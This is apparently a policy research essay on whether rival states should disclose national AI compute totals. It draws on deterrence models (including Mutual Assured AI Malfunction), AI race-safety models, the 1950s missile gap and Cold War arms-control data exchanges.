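The result also depends on C, the loss from acting. At C = 50, the government would never act, because the chance that the stock is more than double the best guess is always below half. At C = 5, it would act even with a factor of 3. Uncertainty about compute should therefore lead to reactions that carry a small loss, such as a larger AI budget, well before it leads to an attack.

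The example assumes that acting always works and that the government must decide immediately. If the government can safely wait a few months, wide uncertainty is a reason to gather more intelligence first. The government can also make the opposite mistake. If the rival really had 6 million H100e, a government with the middle estimate would wait and be caught by surprise, whereas accurate data would have led it to act.

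### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears a rival's AI project has options short of bombing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, and will do so if one of them makes a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, rather than wait to be attacked, so it would have to judge how far its rival had got.

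Their argument is that a state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would have several ways to stop it:

- spying on the developer's staff and communications;
- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them;
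- missile strikes on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might not recognise covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also think defence is impractical, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

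They recommend transparency into data centers, including inspections, so that states can distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer services without relying on espionage alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for hidden deployments. They also warn that rumours alone could make a state fear that its rival was about to take a dangerous gamble. A national compute total would provide much less transparency than they recommend.

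*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to be stable. It describes two possible errors. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Washington prepares to sabotage Chinese projects, and the two sides may then escalate. In a false negative, American intelligence misses a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

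Arnold thinks chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms for the lower cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress could be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once.

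A declared total would not prevent the false positive that Arnold describes, because in that case the United States has seen the chips but misread their purpose. It would be more useful against an error of quantity, such as a belief that China had 5 million H100e when it had 2 million. To correct errors about purpose, states would have to account for how they use their chips. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, discusses this possibility in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "dark compute" to mean computing power whose use is unaccounted for, and suggests that verification could reduce it to an acceptable level.

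Espionage is a risky substitute for openness. Arnold points out that spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to overtake it. Each side might also spread false information to make its progress look slower and avoid sabotage. The threat of sabotage strengthens one of the incentives to mislead that Fearon describes, because a state that expects an attack once it looks too strong has good reason to report a low total.

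### The uncertain period before very advanced AI

Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her essay for the same collection that the most dangerous time may be before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. In this period, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states know that major advances are coming but not how close their rivals are. They may therefore assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, which alarms their rivals. Her precedent is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

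Kreps concludes that faster development could be safer than slow development, provided that governments can follow each other's progress. She has in mind moderate openness, with published test results and signs of how much compute each developer uses, but does not expect governments to publish their models or training data. Tracking compute and energy use could let states show both capability and restraint without intrusive inspections.

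Brundage disagrees with Kreps about how fast AI should be developed. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. But Kreps's case for openness does not depend on her case for speed. If uncertainty causes miscalculation, better information should help at any pace of development. Fast, secret development would leave states just as uncertain, with less time to correct their mistakes.

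The period Kreps worries about may also be shorter than she expected. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that estimates have fallen quickly and that many people now expect full AGI within a decade. A shorter wait is safer according to Kreps's argument, but it also gives governments less time to agree on what to disclose.

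### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Much of this reasoning depends on the assumption that a lead in AI would be decisive, which Fearon doubts. In his essay in the collection edited at RAND, he argues that even a country with AGI would find it extremely hard to escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a rival, it would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time, in an operation it could never fully test. A rival that feared this could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon concludes that fear of another state getting AGI first does not justify extreme measures such as a pre-emptive attack. In terms of the threshold example, he thinks L is much smaller than many people assume.

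Others emphasise the danger of attacking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

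In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how China might respond if the United States led in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such attacks is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which makes the probability of the whole sequence about 25%.

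These are personal judgements rather than measurements, and Delaney gives strong reasons why China might hold back. It could fear escalation, or expect to catch up quickly by copying American advances. It also has no obvious moment to attack, because the United States could add compute gradually, without taking any step large enough to provoke a response. Delaney points out, however, that China could also escalate gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage.

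Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Kreps, adds that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if Fearon is right that AGI would not defeat nuclear deterrence, a leader who thinks otherwise may still attack. Mueller also notes that some methods of attack would cost very little and that the victim might not know who was responsible. A leader therefore has much stronger reasons to avoid a missile strike on a data center than to avoid a cyberattack that looks like an accident.

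### The missile gap

No known crisis has resulted from one state misjudging another's compute. The closest well-documented parallel is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

The fear began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts knew that the Soviets could build ICBMs but had little evidence of how many they had deployed. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes the CIA's efforts until the late 1950s as shots in the dark. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and improved the estimates somewhat.

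Soviet leaders made the problem worse by exaggerating the size of their missile force in propaganda while having their security services try to keep the real data secret. Both practices fit Fearon's account of why states mislead each other.

US estimates of the Soviet ICBM force varied widely. A national intelligence estimate, NIE 11-8-59, projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, predicted in November 1959 that the Soviets would have about 250 by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963.

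Evidence against these figures appeared early. In April 1960, an American intelligence working group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites in January 1961. They found no Soviet launchers, though the launchers were large enough to show up clearly. In February, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

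The official estimate took longer to change. The June estimate, CIA (1961), was the official view at the height of a crisis over Berlin. Its contents page lists separate positions on the Soviet programme from the State Department and from Army and Navy intelligence. That summer, new satellite photographs and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, pointed to a much smaller force. Weapons and Warfare explains that the new material had little immediate effect because it contradicted what analysts expected and they were still unsure about Penkovsky.

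In September, the intelligence agencies finally made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), now available from the State Department. They now believed the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers able to fire at the United States. The Soviets had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one. Air Force intelligence still disagreed and put the number at about 50.

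| Source of the figure | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| National estimate, NIE 11-8-59 | 140–200 on launchers | No figure given here |
| Air Force intelligence chief, November 1959 | About 250 missiles, 185 on launchers | 800 missiles, 640 on launchers |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 75–125 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers | About 250 launchers |

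If the September 1961 figure was right, the national estimate in the first row was about 6 to 20 times too high. Later evidence supports the revision. Another estimate published by the State Department put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 105 to 120 in October 1963. That was within the range the agencies had forecast for mid-1963 and less than half the Air Force's figure.

The threshold example deals only with how wide an estimate is, but the missile gap shows that the best guess itself can be badly wrong. The original range of 140 to 200 missiles looks precise, yet the true number was far below it. A compute estimate could fail in the same way if analysts assumed that a country had installed all the chips it could obtain.

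By the time the agencies corrected the error, it had affected American politics and spending. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs and other intelligence suggesting that Soviet claims were false, but for security reasons he would not share this intelligence with his political opponents, and his reassurances did not convince them. The Air Force used its forecasts to press for a larger budget. In his first State of the Union address, in January 1961, Kennedy announced that he was speeding up the Polaris missile submarine programme and the entire missile programme.

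CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, concludes that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and points to the effect of Soviet missile and space successes on officials, legislators and the public. The agency had an interest in defending its record, but the alarm began before most of the estimates, which supports part of its case. A more accurate count of Soviet missiles might have reduced the fear without removing it.

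The United States responded to the missile gap by building more missiles, which was much cheaper than attacking the Soviet Union. The episode is therefore good evidence that overestimating a rival can speed up an arms race, but weak evidence that it leads to preventive action.

The missile gap is also weak evidence for declarations. American satellites and a spy corrected the error without any Soviet report of missile numbers. A Soviet declaration in 1959 might have repeated the propaganda. The satellites succeeded even though American intelligence agencies claimed good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. Launch sites were easy to spot because they were large, stayed in one place and resembled the ones at the test range. Large data centers are also easy to spot, but smuggled and rented chips are not.

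## When revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information about a rival can do harm, although better figures might have calmed American fears about Soviet missiles. Two states that learn they are nearly equal in capability may both drop precautions to get ahead, which makes an accident with the technology more likely. A state that learns its rival is as strong as it feared may decide to attack.

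### Trading safety for speed

The argument about dropped precautions began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a short mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

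A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied this model to two states and added luck. Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, makes a state's chance of winning depend on its lead in performance and on the race's decisiveness, m:

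chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the better performance always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed. Each state chooses its safety level to maximise:

own safety × chance of winning + (1 − enmity) × rival's safety × chance that the rival wins

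Capability here means what a state brings to the race, such as its GDP and military spending. Every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, is equally likely. When μ is larger, differences in capability tend to matter more than what a state can gain by cutting corners.

Both models compare three cases:

- **Unknown:** neither state knows its own capability or its rival's.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own.
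- **Public:** each state knows both.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the unknown case was close to the position of AI developers in 2013, who knew their budgets and staff but not how hard AI would be to build.

### A worked example

Suppose the state with the better performance always wins, enmity is 0.9, and the stronger state has a capability of 1.2.

If capabilities are private, each state chooses a safety level equal to its own capability divided by 1 plus enmity. With a capability of 1.2 and enmity of 0.9, the stronger state chooses 1.2 ÷ 1.9 = 0.63, so the chance of disaster is 37% regardless of its rival's capability. The stronger state gives up some safety because it cannot rule out that its rival is close behind.

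If capabilities are public, the stronger state looks at the gap instead. To overtake it, the weaker state would have to cut its own safety level to just below the leader's level minus the gap. That is worth doing only if:

leader's safety − gap > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the rival would not benefit from overtaking. This level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, the gap is 0.9, so the leader takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. Against a rival at 1.11, the gap is 0.09, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

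In this example, openness reduces the risk when the gap is more than about 0.57 and increases it when the gap is smaller. If the weaker state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.2, the average risk under openness is 37.5%, almost the same as under secrecy.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over every possible pair of capabilities, still assuming that the better performer always wins:

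| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Openness is safer than secrecy in the top row and about twice as dangerous in the bottom row. When μ is large, a reckless winner is rare under secrecy, because both states would have to be weak. Under openness, two strong states can also race recklessly if their capabilities are close.

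### How much depends on decisiveness

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. If two states know they are exactly equal, the payoffs in the 2023 model imply a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), again capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 63% when m is 6 and 89% when m is 20. With luck, a wide gap still reduces the risk but no longer eliminates it. At m = 6 and a gap of 0.9, the chance of disaster is about 17%, partly because the weaker state takes few precautions and sometimes wins.

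Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the unknown case is never more dangerous than the private one. Whether openness is safer than secrecy depends on m. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. The extra risk from openness eventually shrinks toward zero, because both risks approach about 49% as m increases without limit. The extra risk persists only if μ is larger, as in the bottom row of the table. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities is harmful only if the race is highly decisive.

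Nobody can measure m directly. The paper suggests that it is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, or when states are confident about how fast they will progress. The atomic bomb race became more decisive over time. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The United States tested the bomb although some of its physicists still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

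The 2023 paper treated human-level AI as decades away, which would suggest a race with low decisiveness (m). Forecasts have since become much shorter, and developers now improve an existing kind of system by adding compute, with fairly predictable results. Both changes suggest a higher m, so the objection to openness is probably stronger now than it was then. Luck still matters, though, because a better algorithm can let a developer with fewer chips catch up.

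Two related models differ on which gap between states is most dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk*, risk under openness peaks when the two states are equal. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile state that is slightly behind gambles on an unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile state does not gamble in this way unless it catches up. A close and hostile pursuer is dangerous in both models, but helping it close the last part of the gap raises the risk in the first model and lowers it in the second.

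The 2023 model also leaves out much of what governments do. Its two states cannot spy on each other, make an agreement or choose whether to disclose their capabilities, and both know exactly how decisive the race is. The researchers who built the model warn on the forum against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one case for each combination of secrecy or openness and a large or small gap.

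| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk |
| **Public** | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | Space race: high risk |

The authors think the missile race supports disclosure, because a credible count of Soviet missiles might have prevented the American build-up. They also argue that Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, held back partly because everyone could see how far both countries were behind the nuclear powers.

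The other two cases support secrecy. Sputnik showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, completed a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how advanced its programme was.

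These cases are weak evidence. Sputnik shows that a visible rival makes a government hurry, but not that it drops precautions. South Africa's rivals may not have been able to race even if they had known. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model rather than to test it.

### When an accurate figure confirms a fear

Disclosure can also provoke an attack, even if the technology itself is perfectly safe. In the earlier threshold example, a government attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival holds over 5 million H100e. If the rival declares a true total above 5 million and the government believes it, the government will attack, even if it had previously put the chance below 20%.

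- With the middle estimate, the government saw a 15% chance that the rival was over the threshold, so it would have waited. After the declaration it attacks if the figure is over 5 million. Disclosure raises the chance of an attack from zero to 15%.
- With the widest estimate, the government saw a 24% chance and would have attacked anyway. After the declaration it attacks only if the figure is over 5 million. Disclosure lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 24%.

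A declaration therefore helps a state whose rival is already prepared to act on suspicion, but harms one whose rival would otherwise have given it the benefit of the doubt. Uncertainty alone could never justify an attack at a cost of 50, but a confirmed total of 6 million would lead to one, because the feared loss is 100.

A state that tries to reassure its rivals can instead confirm their fears. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could tighten oversight of its most secret military programmes if they produce weapons designed with AI. They acknowledge that rivals could infer from this that such weapons are on the way, and that it might even provoke a preventive war. They expect the benefits to outweigh these risks, because new oversight rules would be weak evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. A compute total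 far above what a rival expected would be stronger evidence.

### What this implies for the United States and China

The United States has far more compute than China. On Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American cloud companies own more than ten times as much as all Chinese companies. Adding estimates for smuggled and rented chips lowers the ratio to roughly five to one.

American and Chinese models are much closer in capability. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Estimates varied more after the Chinese company Moonshot released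 Kimi K3 in July. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes an American analyst who thinks China has caught up.

The gap looks even smaller in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Stanford study that found the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%. But a few percentage points can represent months of work, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest leading models on hacking tasks.

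A compute stock resembles what the race model calls capability, because a state brings it to the race, while a test score is closer to performance. If compute is treated as capability, the two countries are far apart, and publishing their totals should make both more careful. But each can already see that the other's models perform about as well as its own, so much of the pressure to cut corners exists without any declaration. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

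Disclosing a total would be dangerous if it were much larger than the other state expected. If China declared 8 million H100e when Washington expected 2 or 3 million, American officials would learn that the race was close in compute as well as in models. A Chinese total at the low end of current estimates could instead reassure them that the United States was well ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause. In its model, the leader may pause because it is comfortably ahead, but the state that is behind is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. Beijing might react that way to an American total much larger than it expected, although American companies publish so much that a big surprise is unlikely.

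One reply to the objection is that a total reveals much less than a state's capability. Most AI compute does not belong to the developers of the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the world total. Two countries with equal totals could therefore be putting very different amounts of compute into their leading models, and neither could conclude from the totals alone that they were close in capability. This reply is sound, but it also weakens the case for disclosure, because a total that reveals too little to start a race to the bottom also does less to reassure a rival that no such race is under way.

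### Whether a leading state can show restraint

A second reply is that states can combine disclosure with restraint. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Disclosure would help identify which state was behind and by how much. The leader would still have to convince its rival that it would not exploit its lead.

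Patell and Guest examine that problem by supposing that the United States is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. They use four signalling games, which all have the same three steps:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. War is costly for both.
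3. If the rival waited, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it to destroy the rival's sovereignty. For the rival, that is worse than war.

The games differ only in when the leader pays for its signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it keep an aggressive leader in check? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks its commitment | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination |
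| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it keeps its commitment | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Sunk-cost and instalment-cost signals fail because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. It will accept any sacrifice that a restrained leader would accept, wait until it has its advantage and then attack. The two signals that work change what the leader wants to do later. In the basic games, both types of leader send the same signal, so the rival cannot tell which type it faces.

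Declaring a compute total may harm the leader by exposing something useful to an enemy, but that harm is the same whether or not the leader later behaves well. In these games, an honest declaration alone is therefore not evidence of the leader's intentions.

Making the penalty large enough is difficult. A state with an overwhelming advantage might not care about its reputation, and sums that look enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest that AI chips could serve as one form of deposit. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

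Leaders also change. Patell and Guest show that even a signal that works today fails if the chance, p, that a restrained leader later turns aggressive is too high. The rival waits only if:

p ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of being dominated

This is the same rule as in the threshold example, applied to a leader's intentions instead of its stock of chips.

These games assume that the leader will certainly gain an overwhelming advantage. A real rival would doubt whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it first and whether it would last. Patell and Guest argue that, because of these doubts, modest measures could be enough to keep the rival from attacking. Some of those measures would depend on knowing about compute. For example, if the United States promised not to build certain AI systems, its rivals would want evidence that it had no secret data centers for training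 them. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the country.

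## What earlier exchanges of military and nuclear data achieved

Rival governments have exchanged counts of missiles, troops and bomb material since the 1970s, which gives some evidence of what an exchange of compute totals might achieve. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the nuclear agreements, including treaties that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limit the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest checking system of each type has had no known major failure, but weaker systems failed when Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under agreements that concentrated on declared ones.

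The strongest verification systems may have been less effective than this record suggests. Investigators know of only a few serious attempts to cheat under them, and Baker notes that the public would not hear about a violation that stayed secret. States may also have accepted thorough checks because they already intended to comply.

### Missiles: SALT II and New START

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, capped the combined number of long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers on each side. In a memorandum, the two governments agreed how many each had held on 1 November 1978. Each also declared its current numbers on the day they signed the treaty. The figures below come from FAS (1979), the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty papers. The totals are sums of those figures.

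| | US, Nov 1978 | USSR, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| – for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
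| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The numbers mattered because they determined how much each side had to give up. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by The American Presidency Project, limits each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. To meet the lower limit, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 in all, and the United States 33.

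The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, explains that the treaty provided for no inspections. Each government could, however, compare the other's declaration with its own satellite photographs, so American intelligence learned little about Soviet numbers from the declaration. The declaration was more useful for establishing which weapons counted toward the totals. For example, the Soviet Backfire bomber was not included in the heavy bomber total, and Leonid Brezhnev confirmed in a separate written statement that production would not exceed 30 a year. A compute total would need similar agreements about borderline products, such as gaming processors that can also run AI models.

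The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a starting count for SALT II, but this did not prevent a dispute over later compliance. They planned to update the data at regular meetings of a joint commission, according to Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*. The United States never ratified the treaty, and in 1986 President Reagan abandoned its limits, accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the permitted number of launchers and bombers and of encrypting data from missile tests.

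New START, which took effect in 2011, provided much more detail. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, including their locations. The public saw mainly totals. In the last full exchange, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420, against a limit of 1,550. Governments exchanging compute figures could likewise give each other details that they did not publish.

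Detailed data made false reports easier to expose. Baker points out that one inspection can disprove the figure for a single base, whereas disproving a national total requires knowing about many bases. For example, if a state with 50 missiles at each of 20 bases wanted to declare only 960 of its 1,000 missiles, and had to report each base separately, it would have to give a false figure for at least one base.

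- If it must report a figure for each base, it might report 40 missiles instead of 50 at four of them. A rival that inspects 10 bases at random has a 96% chance of visiting at least one of the four. Baker gives 10 as the lowest annual inspection quota in treaties of this kind.
- If it reports only the total, inspectors who visit 19 bases will count 950 missiles, which is consistent with 960. They must visit all 20 to expose the lie.

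This advantage disappears if the state keeps the extra 40 missiles at an undeclared base. New START inspectors visited only declared sites, and the two governments relied on satellites and, presumably, spies to find any others.

The exchange also depended on political relations. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the two sides kept exchanging data for nearly three years. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending its figures. The United States then withheld its own.

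New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced its data exchange. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reported that President Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day the Kremlin said both sides had agreed to start talks quickly, according to AP's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits in the meantime, and that negotiations had still not begun by December.

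In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention exchanging data, and they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has resisted three-way arms control talks since 2020. It wants the United States and Russia to reduce their much larger arsenals first, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. China also has less compute than the United States and might take the same position in talks about compute.

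A government can publish a total without a treaty, but it can also stop at any time, so a rival cannot rely on continued releases. The United States declared the size of its warhead stockpile in July 2024, but the figure was for September 2023. United Nations (2025) describes such releases as irregular, with the previous one in 2021.

### Troops: the Vienna talks

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in central Europe. They could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact already had there. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls manpower the principal "currency" of the negotiations, and NATO's members had to agree among themselves on an intelligence estimate of Warsaw Pact troops.

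NATO estimated the Warsaw Pact forces under discussion at 956,000 ground troops and 224,000 air force personnel, according to the encyclopedia article *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*. The Warsaw Pact's own figures, presented in 1976, were about 805,000 and 182,000, roughly 193,000 fewer people in total.

The gap between the two counts of Warsaw Pact troops mattered because NATO wanted both sides to reduce their ground troops to a common ceiling of about 700,000 each. The Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count and 256,000 by NATO's. If NATO's estimate was right but NATO had accepted the Warsaw Pact's count, the Warsaw Pact could have made the agreed cut and still had about 150,000 more troops than the ceiling allowed. Both sides presented updated figures in 1980, but they never settled how much of the gap came from different counting rules and how much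 from concealment.

The dispute may have been about more than counting. Bluth, a scholar of international relations who used newly opened archives, found that the Eastern side wanted to preserve its advantages while restricting West German forces. With those aims, it had little reason to accept a higher count of its own forces.

By 1988 the Soviet view had changed. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers*, the minutes of a Warsaw Pact meeting that July (from RRCHNM, an American university's history archive), shows the ministers preparing to publish figures on their forces. "We can no longer hide anything," said the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov. He said the figures had to be exact because the other side already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Warsaw Pact understated its forces, Western intelligence would notice, and if it overstated them to hide a weakness,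 inspectors would check on the spot.

Yazov's argument applies to compute. A state may declare its total honestly without inspections if it expects its rival to recognise a lie, but the rival can only recognise lies larger than its own margin of error. ChinaTalk's supply-side range for China is 3 million H100e wide, so a false figure could be a million too low and still fall inside it. Intelligence agencies may have a narrower estimate, but that would deter a lie only if the declaring state believed they had one.

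The ministers also planned to publish only totals, without a breakdown by country or region, and to prepare their propaganda so that the West could not use the figures to justify a new round of the arms race. They also disagreed with NATO about what the numbers meant. Yazov acknowledged that the Warsaw Pact had about 30,000 more tanks but said NATO's were better. Two governments could disagree in the same way about totals given in H100e, a unit that measures a chip's speed but not its memory.

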